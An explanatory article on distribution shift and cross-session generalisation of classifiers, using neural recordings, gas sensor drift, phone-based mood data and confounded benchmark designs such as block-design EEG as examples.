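# How well trained classifiers work on data from new recording days, animals and conditions

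## What does it mean for a classifier to generalise to a new recording day?

A classifier is a program that assigns each observation to one of a fixed set of categories. It generalises to a new recording day if its error stays low on data from a day that played no part in building it. Neuroscientists use classifiers to tell from electrical recordings whether a mouse is asleep, animal behaviour researchers use them to find fights in video, and engineers use them to turn muscle signals into words. The recordings usually come from separate sessions spread over days or months. A laboratory builds its classifier from the sessions it has and then applies it to later ones, where it often makes more mistakes.

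The measurements that describe an observation are its features, written x. In a sleep recording, they might be the strength of the brain signal in several frequency bands over a few seconds. The correct category is the label, y, which a human scorer normally supplies. A learning algorithm takes a training set of labelled observations and picks a rule f, from a family of candidate rules, that makes few errors on them. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) points out that the error on the training set is a poor guide to the error on new data, and sometimes far too low, because a flexible rule can fit chance patterns in the training examples. Researchers therefore hold back some labelled observations as a test set and count the rule's errors on those.

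Estimating a classifier's error in use from its error on a test set assumes that the training and test observations are independent draws from one probability distribution p(x, y), and that the observations the classifier is later used on come from the same distribution. If both hold, a larger test set gives a more precise estimate.

Recordings from animals and people seldom meet this assumption. A mouse is recorded on several days, each day has one or more sessions (continuous periods of recording with one setup), and each session yields hundreds or thousands of short epochs or video frames. Mice are also grouped by cage, cohort and laboratory. *Statistical practice and transparent reporting in the neurosciences* lists shared housing, cohort, handler and repeated trials within a session among the common reasons why some data points are more similar to each other than to the rest. *Multilevel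 analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* found that at least 53 per cent of papers in five prominent neuroscience journals used several observations from the same cluster, such as one neuron or one mouse.

The intraclass correlation measures how much observations from the same recording session resemble each other. *Flexible cue anchoring strategies enable stable head direction coding* gives it as σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_e²), where σ_b² is the variance between sessions and σ_e² the variance within them. It is 0 when the session makes no difference to an observation, and 1 when all observations in a session are alike. *Breakdown of local information processing may underlie isoflurane anesthesia effects* reports values of 0.35 and 0.19 across recordings for two anaesthetised ferrets.

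The number of independent units in a study therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), 600 epochs of brain recording from 30 people count as 30 independent units for a claim about new people. By the same reasoning, 10,000 video frames from four days count as four independent units for a claim about new days.

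### The error within a day and the error on a new day

A more accurate description gives each day d its own distribution, p(x, y | d). *AESSI* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which decodes silently mouthed sentences from electrodes around the ear, models this in two steps. First, the session's conditions z, including electrode placement, skin contact and the wearer's state that day, are drawn from a distribution p(z). Each observation is then drawn from p(x | z, y). Observations in a session resemble each other because they share one z, and a new session brings a new z.

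Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, treat the general case, in which whole distributions are themselves independent draws from a population of distributions. Their measure of success is a double average, over the observations of a day and then over days. Write R(f, d) for the probability that the rule f gives the wrong label to an observation from day d, and f_d for a rule trained on day d. Three quantities follow:

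- The within-day error is R(f_d, d), the error on fresh observations from the training day.
- The expected error on a new day is the average of R(f_d, d′) over all the days d′ that might come next.
- The gap is the expected error on a new day minus the within-day error.

Nobody has recorded every day that might come next. In practice, researchers average a classifier's score over the days they have, as *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) notes for domains in general (a domain is any group of data with its own distribution, such as a day or a hospital). Each day should have the same weight, or a few long sessions will dominate the average. *Association profile conditioning in a set-temporal transformer for cross-session intracortical motor decoding* (2026) does this by computing one score per session and then taking the plain mean over sessions.

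The gap in accuracy between the old day and the new one can mislead if the new day is simply harder. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with real differences between training and test data, gives the example of a program that finds wheat heads in photographs. Some regions plant wheat more densely, and dense wheat is difficult for any program, including one trained in that region. The drop in performance between regions then overstates the harm done by the change of region. Koh and colleagues prefer to compare a model trained elsewhere with one whose training data included the test domains, using the same test data for both. For recording days, this means using the same new observations to test the old classifier and one trained on the new day. This comparison is more useful for improving the method, because it leaves out the part of the loss that no classifier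 could avoid. A user who wants to know how far to discount a published accuracy needs the plain difference between the old day and the new one.

Describing each day with a single distribution is also a simplification, because the data can change within a session. In a check on ten sessions from *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark of neural recordings from 139 animals, performance fell sharply from validation to test in nearly all ten when the test trials came later in the session than the validation trials. When the two sets of trials alternated, the scores roughly agreed. If a signal drifts slowly, data from tomorrow will look more like today's than data from next month will, so a score for "a new day" means little without the time between the training and test days.

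### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the classifier is used on. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that researchers named the types of shift inconsistently, using several names for the same idea and sometimes giving different ideas the same name. Three terms cover most of what matters here, and they correspond to the factors of the joint distribution, p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y).

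In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. *Domain Adaptation Methods for Lab-to-Field Human Context Recognition* describes an example with smartphone sensors, in which volunteers following a script produce a different mix of readings from people going about their day, although a given reading may still indicate the same activity. According to Dockès and colleagues, a flexible classifier trained on enough data can stay accurate after such a change, because the relation it learned still holds. A classifier that is too simple, such as one that fits a straight line to a curved relation, is accurate only where the training data were dense, and it fails when the inputs shift away from that region. Neither classifier is guaranteed to be accurate in regions where there were no training data.

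In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same input should get a different label. Differences between human annotators are one source. Segalin, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *The Mouse Action Recognition System (MARS) software pipeline*, had eight trained people label the same ten videos of interacting mice frame by frame, to find out how far people within and between laboratories agree on what counts as a behaviour and when it starts. If one annotator marks an attack as starting at the lunge and another at the bite, the same frames get different labels. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call this annotation shift and see no clear remedy other than recalibrating the labels or redoing part of the annotation.

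In prevalence shift, the share of each class, p(y), changes while each class looks the same. Barger, Frye and colleagues (2019), in *Robust, automated sleep scoring by a compact neural network*, simulate a control mouse that sleeps 70 per cent of the time and a sleep-deprived mouse that sleeps 30 per cent. A classifier trained on the control mouse learns a prior probability of sleep that is too high for the sleep-deprived one. When the new shares are known, Bayes' rule corrects the predicted probabilities without retraining. In sleep experiments, though, the change in shares is often what the scientist wants to measure.

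The categories of shift can overlap. When the features separate the classes perfectly, a change in the class proportions alters p(x) but not p(y | x), so it is also a covariate shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) avoids this overlap by using "covariate shift" only for cases in which p(x | y) also changes.

### A worked example: a signal that sits higher on some days

A simple example has two equally common classes, A and B, and a single feature. On the training day, the feature follows a normal distribution with mean −1 in class A and +1 in class B, and with standard deviation 1 in both. The best rule assigns observations above 0 to B and the rest to A. An observation from either class falls on the correct side with probability Φ(1), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so the accuracy is 84 per cent.

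On another day, the whole signal is higher by b, but the threshold is unchanged. The signal for class B then exceeds the threshold with probability Φ(1 + b), the signal for class A stays below it with probability Φ(1 − b), and the accuracy is ½[Φ(1 − b) + Φ(1 + b)].

| Day offset b | Class A correct | Class B correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 93% | 81% |
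| 1 | 50% | 98% | 74% |
| 2 | 16% | 99.9% | 58% |

Small offsets reduce accuracy only slightly, because fewer errors on class B largely make up for more errors on class A. At b = 2 the classifier labels almost everything B. The feature still carries as much information about the classes as before, and setting the threshold at b would restore the accuracy to 84 per cent.

Now let b vary from day to day, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An observation from class B equals 1 plus the day's offset plus its own noise. Offset and noise each have variance 1, so their sum has variance 2, and the observation exceeds the threshold with probability Φ(1/√2), about 76 per cent. Observations from class A fall below the threshold with the same probability. The expected error on a new day is therefore 24 per cent, 8 percentage points higher than the within-day error of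 16 per cent. Half of the days have an accuracy above 79 per cent, about a third fall below 74 per cent and one in twenty falls below 58 per cent, so a test on a single new day could give a result far from the average accuracy of 76 per cent.

The calculation overestimates the classifier's accuracy because it assumes that the training day has an offset of exactly zero. A real training day has its own offset, and the threshold is set at that offset. The difference between two days' offsets has variance 2, so the expected accuracy drops to Φ(1/√3), or 72 per cent. Training on many days moves the threshold back towards 0 and the accuracy back towards 76 per cent, the highest that any fixed threshold on this feature can achieve.

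If ρ is the intraclass correlation, meaning the correlation between observations of the same class on the same day, the expected accuracy with the threshold at 0 is Φ(√(1 − ρ)). The example has ρ = 0.5. The ferrets' values of 0.35 and 0.19 would give accuracies of 79 and 82 per cent, so even a modest correlation within sessions lowers the expected accuracy by a few percentage points.

A feature value of 0.5 belongs to class B with probability 73 per cent on the training day and 27 per cent on a day with b = 1. The same input calls for a different answer, so this is concept shift, although nobody has redefined the classes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also call it concept shift when the label causes the features, as sleep causes a certain brain signal. For such problems, they define concept shift as a change in p(x | y) with p(y) constant. Unlike a disagreement between annotators, an offset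 can be estimated from the new day's recordings and subtracted. Even this correction goes wrong if the class shares have changed as well, because both changes move the mean of the recording. Barger and colleagues demonstrate this problem with two Gaussian classes much like these.

Prevalence shift alone can lower accuracy by a comparable amount. If class B makes up 70 per cent of the training day's data and there is no offset, the best threshold moves down to −0.42 and gives 86 per cent accuracy. On a day when B makes up 30 per cent, that threshold gives 78 per cent, while a threshold of +0.42 would give 86 per cent.

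### How researchers score a classifier

Accuracy, the share of observations labelled correctly, is not very informative when one class is rare. If a mouse is awake for 95 per cent of a recording, a program that always answers "awake" is 95 per cent accurate. Balanced accuracy is the share of each class's observations labelled correctly, averaged over the classes with equal weight, and for the same program it is 50 per cent. Macro-F1, which also takes false alarms into account, is the average of the classes' F1 scores, again with equal weight. A class's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of answers naming that class that are right) and recall (the share of the class's observations that the classifier finds). On the day with b = 2 in the example above, accuracy and balanced accuracy are both 58 per cent, but macro-F1 is 0.49.

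Decoders, which predict behaviour or intention from neural activity, often predict a continuous quantity, such as the speed of a hand. The usual score for such predictions is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared prediction errors to the squared deviations of the true values from their mean. A perfect prediction scores 1, a constant guess at the mean scores 0, and there is no lower limit. In a teaching example from *The problem of changing data distributions*, by Solodzhuk, Mao and Lindsay, a network that fits summer fruit prices with an R² of 1.00 scores −9.42 on autumn prices. Negative scores also occur in real decoding. In *Stable Neural Decoding Across Sessions via Task-Conditioned Latent Alignment for Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2026), three existing methods produced them for 62 to 72 per cent of session pairs.

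For systems that turn brain or muscle signals into text, the standard measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the person meant to say. It can exceed 100 per cent. Some studies, such as *ALIGN* (2026), calculate the error rate for phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, to measure how well the neural decoder performs before any language model corrects its output.

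## What changes between one recording day and the next?

An offset like the one in the worked example can come from the sensor, the subject, the surroundings or the people who run the experiment. The cause matters because it determines the kind of shift, and some kinds can't be detected unless somebody labels the recordings again.

Implanted electrodes pick up voltage spikes from nearby neurons. *Self-recalibrating classifiers for intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (Bishop, Chestek and colleagues, 2014) lists several reasons an electrode's spike count for the same movement may change: the electrode array moves relative to the brain, scar tissue builds up, the animal behaves differently, or the neurons themselves change. An electrode that has moved slightly may record other neurons, or the same ones more faintly. Either way, the distribution of spike counts for a given movement, p(x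 | y), changes, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call concept shift.

People who wear electrodes on the skin take them off between sessions and may not put them back in exactly the same place. If a ring of electrodes goes back on the forearm rotated by one position, each channel records roughly what its neighbour recorded the day before, and subtracting an offset does not correct the shift.

Gas sensors change chemically. A metal-oxide sensor has a film heated to 200 to 500 °C, and the film's electrical resistance changes when a gas reacts with the oxygen on its surface. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation in Metal Oxide Semiconductor* (2026), the heat makes the film's grains grow over months and years, which alters its resistance and sensitivity. Sulphur compounds and silicone vapours also poison the sensor by binding permanently to the film's surface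 and blocking it. The sensors in one array drift at different rates and in different directions, which distorts the pattern of readings across the array.

The animal changes too. A neuron that fires at one place in a maze this week may fire at another next month, even though the animal behaves as before. This is called representational drift, and it is another source of concept shift. Learning changes behaviour and the brain together. Arousal and health mainly affect how often each behaviour occurs, which is prevalence shift. For example, a sick mouse sleeps more and fights less. If it also walks more slowly, p(x | y) has changed as well.

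Light is the simplest change in the surroundings. A dimmer lamp darkens every frame of a video, but a dark picture of a fight still shows a fight, so this is covariate shift. Humidity is harder to classify. Water vapour competes with the target gas for space on a sensor's surface, and its effect varies by the hour and by the season. Huerta, Mosqueiro and colleagues (2016) ran an electronic nose, an array of gas sensors used to recognise smells, for 537 days in one author's home to estimate how humidity and temperature alter its signals. The kind of shift depends partly on what the experimenter chose to measure. If a classifier receives humidity as a feature, a wet day can be a case of covariate shift. If it does not, the same sensor reading may point to one gas on a dry day and another on a wet day, which is concept shift.

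The experimenters can produce any of the three kinds by changing the protocol. A new annotator changes only the labels.

### Spike counts in two monkeys

Bishop and colleagues measured the drift of neural signals in two rhesus monkeys, L and I, each with a 96-electrode array in the motor cortex. On every trial, the monkey touched a square in the centre of a screen and then reached for a target in one of seven directions. Monkey L worked on 41 days over a 48-day span, and monkey I on 36 days over a 58-day span, with about 1,700 successful reaches a day. The features were the spike counts on each electrode in a 250-millisecond window starting 150 milliseconds after the go signal. Any voltage that crossed a threshold counted as a spike (for monkey L it also had to have a suitable shape), so nobody had to track individual neurons across days.

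The team tracked the mean spike count over time for each electrode and each direction. The means varied much more between days than within them. The smoothing ran across day boundaries, which tends to hide differences between days, so the true contrast may be larger. The seven means on one electrode also rose and fell together, with correlations across days close to 1. The means did not drift steadily away from their first-day values.

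The classifier was a simple Gaussian naive Bayes model. It treats the count on each electrode as normally distributed around the mean for the reach direction, assumes that the electrodes are independent, and picks the most probable direction. One version was trained on all trials from the first ten days and then stayed fixed. Another was trained from scratch each day on that day's first 400 trials. Both classified the remaining trials of each later day, the kind of comparison that Koh and colleagues recommend.

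| Classifier | Monkey L | Monkey I |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed after day 10 | 60% | 62% |
| Retrained every day | 73% | 80% |
| Self-recalibrating | 74% | 75% |
| Simplified self-recalibrating | 74% | 77% |

Guessing would be correct 14 per cent of the time. The fixed classifier did far better than that, but its accuracy was 13 and 18 percentage points lower than the retrained classifier's, even though the fixed one was trained on about forty times as many trials.

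Accuracy did not get significantly worse as the weeks passed, since a straight line through the daily accuracies had a slope statistically indistinguishable from zero for both monkeys. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the paper probably gives the slopes in the wrong units. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals are −0.006 to 0.006 for monkey L and −0.012 to 0.001 for monkey I, in "percent accuracy per day". But the average accuracies have margins of ±5 points, and day-to-day scatter of that size implies intervals about a hundred times wider. If the slopes are fractions rather than percentages, the best estimate for monkey I is a loss of about half a point a day, and the data are compatible with a loss of one point a day. The mean spike counts are better evidence that the drift has limits, because they showed no steady departure from their starting values. Bishop and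 colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Flint and colleagues, in which a continuous decoder's performance varied greatly from day to day but changed little on average as the decoder aged.

They offer two explanations for the limits. The first is that an automatic procedure set the spike thresholds each morning from two seconds of recording, so the thresholds had a new random error each day. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Flint and colleagues saw the relation between spikes and movement change even with constant thresholds. The second is that the array moves slightly within tissue that itself stays much the same.

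Under bounded drift, each day's offset in the worked example is a new draw from the same distribution, so the expected loss is the same after one day as after a hundred. Under cumulative drift, the loss grows with time. If the offset starts at zero and changes each day by a random step with variance 0.1, then after k days it has variance 0.1k, and the expected accuracy is Φ(1/√(1 + 0.1k)). That is 76 per cent after 10 days, 69 per cent after 30 and 62 per cent after 100.

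#### How the classifier recalibrates itself

Because the seven means on an electrode move together, Bishop and colleagues could describe a new day with one unknown number per electrode instead of seven. They wrote the mean count on day d, for electrode e and direction j, as

μ(d, e, j) = b(d, e) + o(e, j).

The offset o is how far the count for direction j lies above or below the electrode's base value, and it never changes. A new base value b is drawn each day from a normal distribution. Labelled trials from the first ten days are used to estimate the offsets, the spread of the counts and the distribution of b, and after that the classifier needs no more labels.

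At the start of a new day, the classifier knows only which base values are plausible. For each reach, it goes through the following steps:

1. It calculates how probable the observed counts are under each of the seven directions, given what it currently knows about the base values, and answers with the most probable direction.
2. For each direction in turn, it works out what the base values would probably be if that direction were the true one.
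3. It averages the seven results, weighted by the probabilities of the directions, and simplifies the average to a single normal distribution, which it uses for the next reach.

This works without labels because the counts cluster around seven means with known spacing, so the position of the clusters shows the base value. A safeguard resets the uncertainty about any electrode whose counts suddenly look wrong, but it clearly improved accuracy on only three days for monkey L and none for monkey I.

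The simplified version uses a running average of each electrode's counts as the base value. The average starts from the training days' value, which is given the weight of n₀ trials so that the first few real trials don't have too much influence. The team chose n₀ by leaving out one training day at a time and testing on it. The running average is only correct if the monkey reaches in all directions equally often. A user who mostly reached to the left would shift the average even if the electrodes hadn't drifted. Barger and colleagues demonstrated this confusion between offset and prevalence shift. The full version avoids it by estimating the direction of each reach before updating the base values.

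Both versions recovered most of the loss. For monkey L they matched the retrained classifier, and for monkey I they stayed 5 and 3 points below it, a small but statistically significant difference. The full version had no visible warm-up period, while the simplified one was slightly less accurate in the first 20 trials of a day. These results come from stored recordings, so the monkeys could not see the classifier's answers. A monkey that could see them might adapt its brain activity, which could raise or lower accuracy.

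### Gas sensors over three years

Ageing and poisoning are hard to reverse, so a gas sensor should drift further from its starting point than an electrode that moves about in stable tissue. Vergara, Vembu and colleagues exposed the same 16 metal-oxide sensors to six gases over three years and found that drift degraded their classifiers (*Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles*, 2012). Their dataset of 13,910 measurements has become the standard test for drift correction.

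The laboratory kept conditions as constant as it could. *Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) describes sensors in an airtight chamber, with a constant heater voltage and computer-controlled gas flow. Each measurement consisted of 50 seconds of dry air, 100 seconds of gas and 200 seconds of dry air. Each sensor provides eight features, two for the steady response and six for its rise and decay, for a total of 128. The dataset groups the measurements into ten batches in chronological order.

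*Domain Adaptation Extreme Learning Machines for Drift Compensation in E-nose Systems* (Zhang and Zhang, 2015) lists accuracies from an earlier study for a support vector machine, a common classifier that looks for the widest margin between classes. In one test, the classifier was trained only on batch 1. In the other, it was trained each time on the batch just before the test batch.

| Test batch | Months | Trained on batch 1 | Trained on the preceding batch |
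|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3–10 | 74% | 74% |
| 3 | 11–13 | 61% | 88% |
| 4 | 14–15 | 51% | 90% |
| 5 | 16 | 18% | 56% |
| 6 | 17–20 | 28% | 43% |
| 7 | 21 | 29% | 84% |
| 8 | 22–23 | 20% | 92% |
| 9 | 24 and 30 | 34% | 63% |
| 10 | 36 | 34% | 23% |

The fixed classifier lost most of its accuracy within 16 months. On batch 5 it was less accurate than always guessing "ammonia", which would have been right 32 per cent of the time. Its accuracy then stayed low but fell no further. Training on recent data raised average accuracy from 39 to 68 per cent. It helped in most batches but not in batch 10, which the laboratory recorded six months after the last measurements of batch 9.

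A single pair of batches can be misleading. In *Using context to make gas classifiers robust to sensor drift*, Warner, Devaraj and Miikkulainen (2020) trained small neural networks on each batch alone, tested them on all the others and averaged the results. Average accuracy fell as the distance between the training and test batches grew. Networks that learned from all earlier batches did much better, averaging 87 per cent accuracy over batches 3 to 10, but dropped to 74 per cent on batch 10.

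The batches differ in more than the age of the sensors. Ammonia makes up 43 per cent of batch 2 and 7 per cent of batch 4. Batches 3 to 5 contain no toluene, so Warner and colleagues left that gas out. A classifier trained on batch 5 had no examples of toluene to learn from, and toluene makes up 20 per cent of batch 6, so it could not have scored above 80 per cent there even with perfect sensors. The laboratory also exposed the sensors to contaminating chemicals between batches. The 2026 review of drift compensation cites a warning from Chang and colleagues that differences in gas concentration between batches can look like drift. The table therefore shows how classifiers performed over three years of laboratory use, and only part of the decline is due to sensor ageing.

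Zhang and Zhang added 20 labelled measurements from the test batch to the training data from batch 1. Their method then scored 81 per cent on batch 5, where the fixed classifier had scored 18 per cent. This suggests that the sensors still responded differently to different gases, despite the low scores.

### Sleep and mood in three groups of students

A good mood on a scale of −3 to +3 may not mean the same thing to different people or in different years, whereas toluene is the same chemical in every batch. For *EmoPhone*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) recorded students at a South Korean university for about four weeks in each of 2020, 2021 and 2022. The features came from the students' own Android phones and a Fitbit wristband, and the phones prompted them several times a day to report how they felt. The three waves contain 53,139 answers from 282 people, of whom only 14 took part more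 than once.

To look for concept shift, the team divided the data into short, medium and long sleep and calculated how often students in each group reported a high value for mood. A stable relation between sleep and mood would give the same rates in all three waves, but high valence (a positive mood) was 20 to 25 percentage points more common in 2021 than in 2022 in every sleep group. Students in 2022 also reported high arousal and high stress less often, however long they had slept. A classifier trained on the 2021 data would therefore overestimate how likely students in 2022 were to be in a good mood after, for example, seven hours' sleep.

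The gap is about the same size in all three sleep groups, so there is little sign that the effect of sleep on mood differed between waves. A general change in how often students report a good mood (prevalence shift) would produce this pattern. But prevalence shift cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues also found that, among answers with the same mood rating, the distribution of sleep durations differed between waves.

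The passage of time may not be the cause either, because the waves also had different participants and took place under different pandemic conditions. The phone sent 15 prompts a day in 2020 and 10 in 2022, and the stress scale, which had run from −3 to +3, ran from 0 to 6 in the last wave. Sleep duration is also only an estimate, based on when the phone's screen was on. According to the paper, nobody can separate these influences in this dataset.

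The inputs changed as well, although battery temperature hardly did. For each feature, Zhang and colleagues calculated the Wasserstein distance between two waves, which is the average distance the values of one wave would have to move to match the distribution of the other. They divided it by the feature's standard deviation to make features comparable. The median distance was 0.18 for phone use between 2020 and 2021, and 0.47 for heart rate and other wristband measurements between 2021 and 2022.

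The measure for mood prediction is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen "high" answer a higher score than a randomly chosen "low" one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best models averaged 0.60 on later answers from the same students, 0.57 on new students in the same wave and 0.54 on a new wave. The advantage over guessing was small even for the same students, and more than half of it was lost on the new wave. Methods that used unlabelled data from the new wave to adapt to its inputs averaged 0.53, slightly less than ordinary classifiers. We would expect this if the relation between inputs and mood had changed too, although the difference is small.

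### Telling two days apart

Comparing features one at a time misses changes in how they vary together. A more general method is to train a second classifier to tell the two days apart. The researcher pools the observations from both days and labels each with its day instead of its behaviour. The classifier learns from some of these observations and predicts the day of the others. Its AUC is the probability that a random observation from the second day gets a higher "second day" score than a random one from the first. An AUC of 0.5 means it cannot tell the days apart, and 1 means it always can.

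In the worked example with two classes and one feature, the best possible day classifier has an AUC of 0.60 at an offset of 0.5, 0.69 at an offset of 1 and 0.84 at an offset of 2. The AUC rises as the original classifier's accuracy falls, so in this example a high AUC is a useful warning of lower accuracy.

Slow fluctuations make any two stretches of recording differ a little, so it helps to compare the AUC between days with the AUC the same method gives for the morning and afternoon of a single day. A change in class proportions also raises the AUC. If class B makes up 70 per cent of one day and 30 per cent of the next, the AUC is 0.67 even though the data within each class have not changed. When both days have labels, the researcher can remove this effect by comparing the days within each class. An AUC near 0.5 may only mean that the day classifier was too simple to find the difference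 between the days.

A shift can be easy to detect without reducing accuracy. If a new lamp changes the brightness of a video and the behaviour classifier does not use brightness, the day classifier can reach an AUC of 1 while the behaviour classifier remains as accurate as before. A change in a feature that the behaviour classifier does use can even increase its accuracy. Suppose the class means in the example are −2 and +2 on the second day instead of −1 and +1. The best day classifier then has an AUC of 0.75, because values far from zero are more likely to come from the second day, but the accuracy of the old threshold rises from 84 to 98 per cent.

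Bishop and colleagues explain that drift changes a classifier's answer only if it makes a different class the most probable one. Their self-recalibrating classifiers sometimes estimated the mean spike counts quite inaccurately but still chose the right direction about as often as the retrained classifier. By contrast, even a small change in input moves the output of a decoder that predicts a cursor's position. This may be why Perge and colleagues, whom Bishop and colleagues cite, found that changes within a single day reduced decoding accuracy in people with brain implants.

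The opposite case, in which accuracy falls but the distribution of the feature doesn't change, is more dangerous. Suppose that classes A and B swap places in the example, so that A now has mean +1 and B has mean −1. Because the two classes are equally common, the feature has the same distribution as before. No day classifier can do better than an AUC of 0.5, and every Wasserstein distance is zero, yet the accuracy falls from 84 to 16 per cent. A complete swap is unlikely in practice, but a change of annotator has a milder effect of the same kind, and only a comparison of labels can reveal it.

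## Can a classifier score well by recognising when the data were recorded?

A researcher can train a classifier to tell two recording days apart. A classifier meant to recognise behaviours or gases can learn to do this by accident if recording time predicts the label well within one dataset. It then scores well on test data from the same recording periods but much worse on data from other periods. This can happen in two ways.

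### Near-copies in the training set

Successive observations in a recording are often almost identical. In a video with 30 frames a second, a mouse barely moves from one frame to the next. Suppose each bout of a behaviour lasts 60 frames, and a researcher randomly assigns 80 per cent of the frames to training and 20 per cent to testing. At least one of the two frames adjacent to a given test frame will be in the training set 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.2 × 0.2), and an adjacent frame has the same label 59 times out of 60.

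A program that finds the most similar training frame and copies its label will therefore be right about 98 per cent of the time, provided the most similar frame is also the nearest in time. It can do this without recognising fights, and would score just as well on made-up labels that changed equally rarely. This is a form of leakage, in which training uses information that would not be available in real use. A video from a new day has no near-copies in the training set, so this method stops working.

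### One class per day

The second mechanism works even when no two observations are alike. It requires class-day confounding, which means that the laboratory recorded different classes at different times. It has four steps:

1. Each recording period leaves a mark on the data, such as a higher baseline or a slightly rotated electrode.
2. The laboratory records only one class in each period, so the mark always goes with that class.
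3. The learning algorithm uses whatever separates the classes in the training data, whether that is the mark or a real difference.
4. A random split draws the test observations from the same periods, so the mark is just as useful there.

Suppose classes A and B in the earlier worked example don't differ at all, and the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both. The laboratory records A on Monday and B on Tuesday, when the whole signal happens to be higher by 2. On a random split, a threshold at 1 then has an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84 per cent, the same as in the earlier example, where the classes did differ. If the laboratory records both classes on Wednesday, the accuracy of the same threshold drops to 50 per cent.

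Extra features make the day easier to recognise. If 16 sensors with independent noise each shift by one standard deviation between Monday and Tuesday, the best classifier can tell the two days apart with an accuracy of Φ(2), or 98 per cent.

### Ten gases in a wind tunnel

In 2013, Vergara and another group of colleagues published a gas-sensor dataset, separate from the three-year one, that became a standard benchmark. They put 72 metal-oxide sensors in a wind tunnel and made 20 recordings of every combination of ten gases, six sensor positions, three wind speeds and five operating voltages, for a total of 18,000 recordings over 16 months. Each lasted 260 seconds, with gas entering the tunnel from second 20 to second 200.

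Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Drift in a popular metal oxide sensor dataset reveals limitations*, took the recording times from the file names. The laboratory had recorded the gases in separate batches, often weeks apart, and had never alternated gases between consecutive recordings. The original paper mentions "a random order", which a reader could easily take to mean that the order of the gases was random too.

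To measure the effect, Dennler and colleagues chose one sensor board, one wind speed and one voltage, which left about 200 recordings. They trained a support vector machine on a random 80 per cent of them and tested it on the rest, and did this for ten random splits. Each classifier received only a tenth of a second of sensor readings. The classifier given the first tenth of a second, recorded about 20 seconds before the gas entered the tunnel, identified the gas with 94.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. From second 40, when the gas had probably reached the sensors, accuracy was 100 per cent.

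The usual correction for drift is to subtract each sensor's starting value from the rest of the recording. This necessarily reduced accuracy at second 0 to chance, because every sensor's average reading there was now zero. But by second 5 the classifier was again clearly better than chance, with no gas in the tunnel. Accuracy rose to about 80 per cent at second 35 and nearly 100 per cent at second 40. Some gas may have reached the sensors by second 35, so the accuracy before second 20 is better evidence of drift.

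Subtraction removes a constant offset but not the drift within a recording, which also varied from batch to batch. Dennler and colleagues suspect that slow recovery from earlier gas exposure is one cause. Within a batch, the previous recording usually used the same gas, so the leftover response of a sensor that had not fully recovered might even help a classifier identify the current gas.

They also tested a part of the dataset with as little drift as possible, using three gases that the laboratory had recorded close together in time (methanol, ethylene and butanol), leaving out the sensor that drifted most and switching to a more stable board. Without subtraction, accuracy was about 75 per cent from the start, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and hardly changed when the gas arrived. With subtraction, accuracy followed the pattern expected in a valid gas test. It was only slightly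 above chance until the gas entered the tunnel, and then rose slowly to just over 60 per cent. The drop from 100 to 60 per cent overstates the effect of confounding, though, because the second board was off to one side of the gas plume and probably received less gas.

Dennler and colleagues found 18 publications that had used the dataset to test gas classifiers. None of them described subtracting the baseline, four had normalised the data in some way, and at least one reported 100 per cent accuracy. The published scores are probably too high, but nobody knows by how much, because the studies used different parts of the data and few shared their code. The dataset is still useful for estimating the distance to a gas source from fluctuations in the plume, which depend little on which gas it is. Researchers could detect the problem only because Vergara and colleagues had published the raw data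 with the recording times.

A newer dataset could serve as a replacement. In *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays* (2025), Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch present 700 recordings of diacetyl, 2-phenylethanol and ethanol, made over 12 months with a 62-sensor electronic nose. It is unclear from the abstract whether they alternated the three substances, so users should check the recording times before testing a classifier on the data.

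### Forty classes of picture, one block each

Classes can also be confounded with recording time over minutes rather than days. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. In 2017, Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues reported that a neural network could tell from less than half a second of EEG which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. Its accuracy was 82.9 per cent, where guessing would give 2.5 per cent. They compared this with an earlier result of 29 per cent for 12 classes.

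Six people each looked at 2,000 photographs, each shown for half a second. All 50 photographs of a class appeared in one 25-second block, followed by 10 seconds of blank screen. The researchers kept all recordings of a given photograph on the same side of the training/test split. Grouping by photograph was the wrong choice, because for each test photograph the training set still contained about 40 others of the same class, seen by the same person in the same 25 seconds. A block is much shorter than a day, but the mechanism is the same. Each class has its own period, so the classifier can recognise the period instead of the photograph.

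Li, Johansen and colleagues (2020), in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, reanalysed the data and made new recordings of six people. An early version of the paper, *Training on the test set?* (2018), has new recordings from only one person but gives the following accuracies:

| Test | Recordings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original program and split | 2017 | 94% |
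| Same, without slow fluctuations | 2017 | 30–32% |
| Classifier tested on a new person | 2017 | 2–4% |
| Pictures in random order, true labels | New | 1–3% |
| Pictures in random order, arbitrary block labels | New | Up to 100% |

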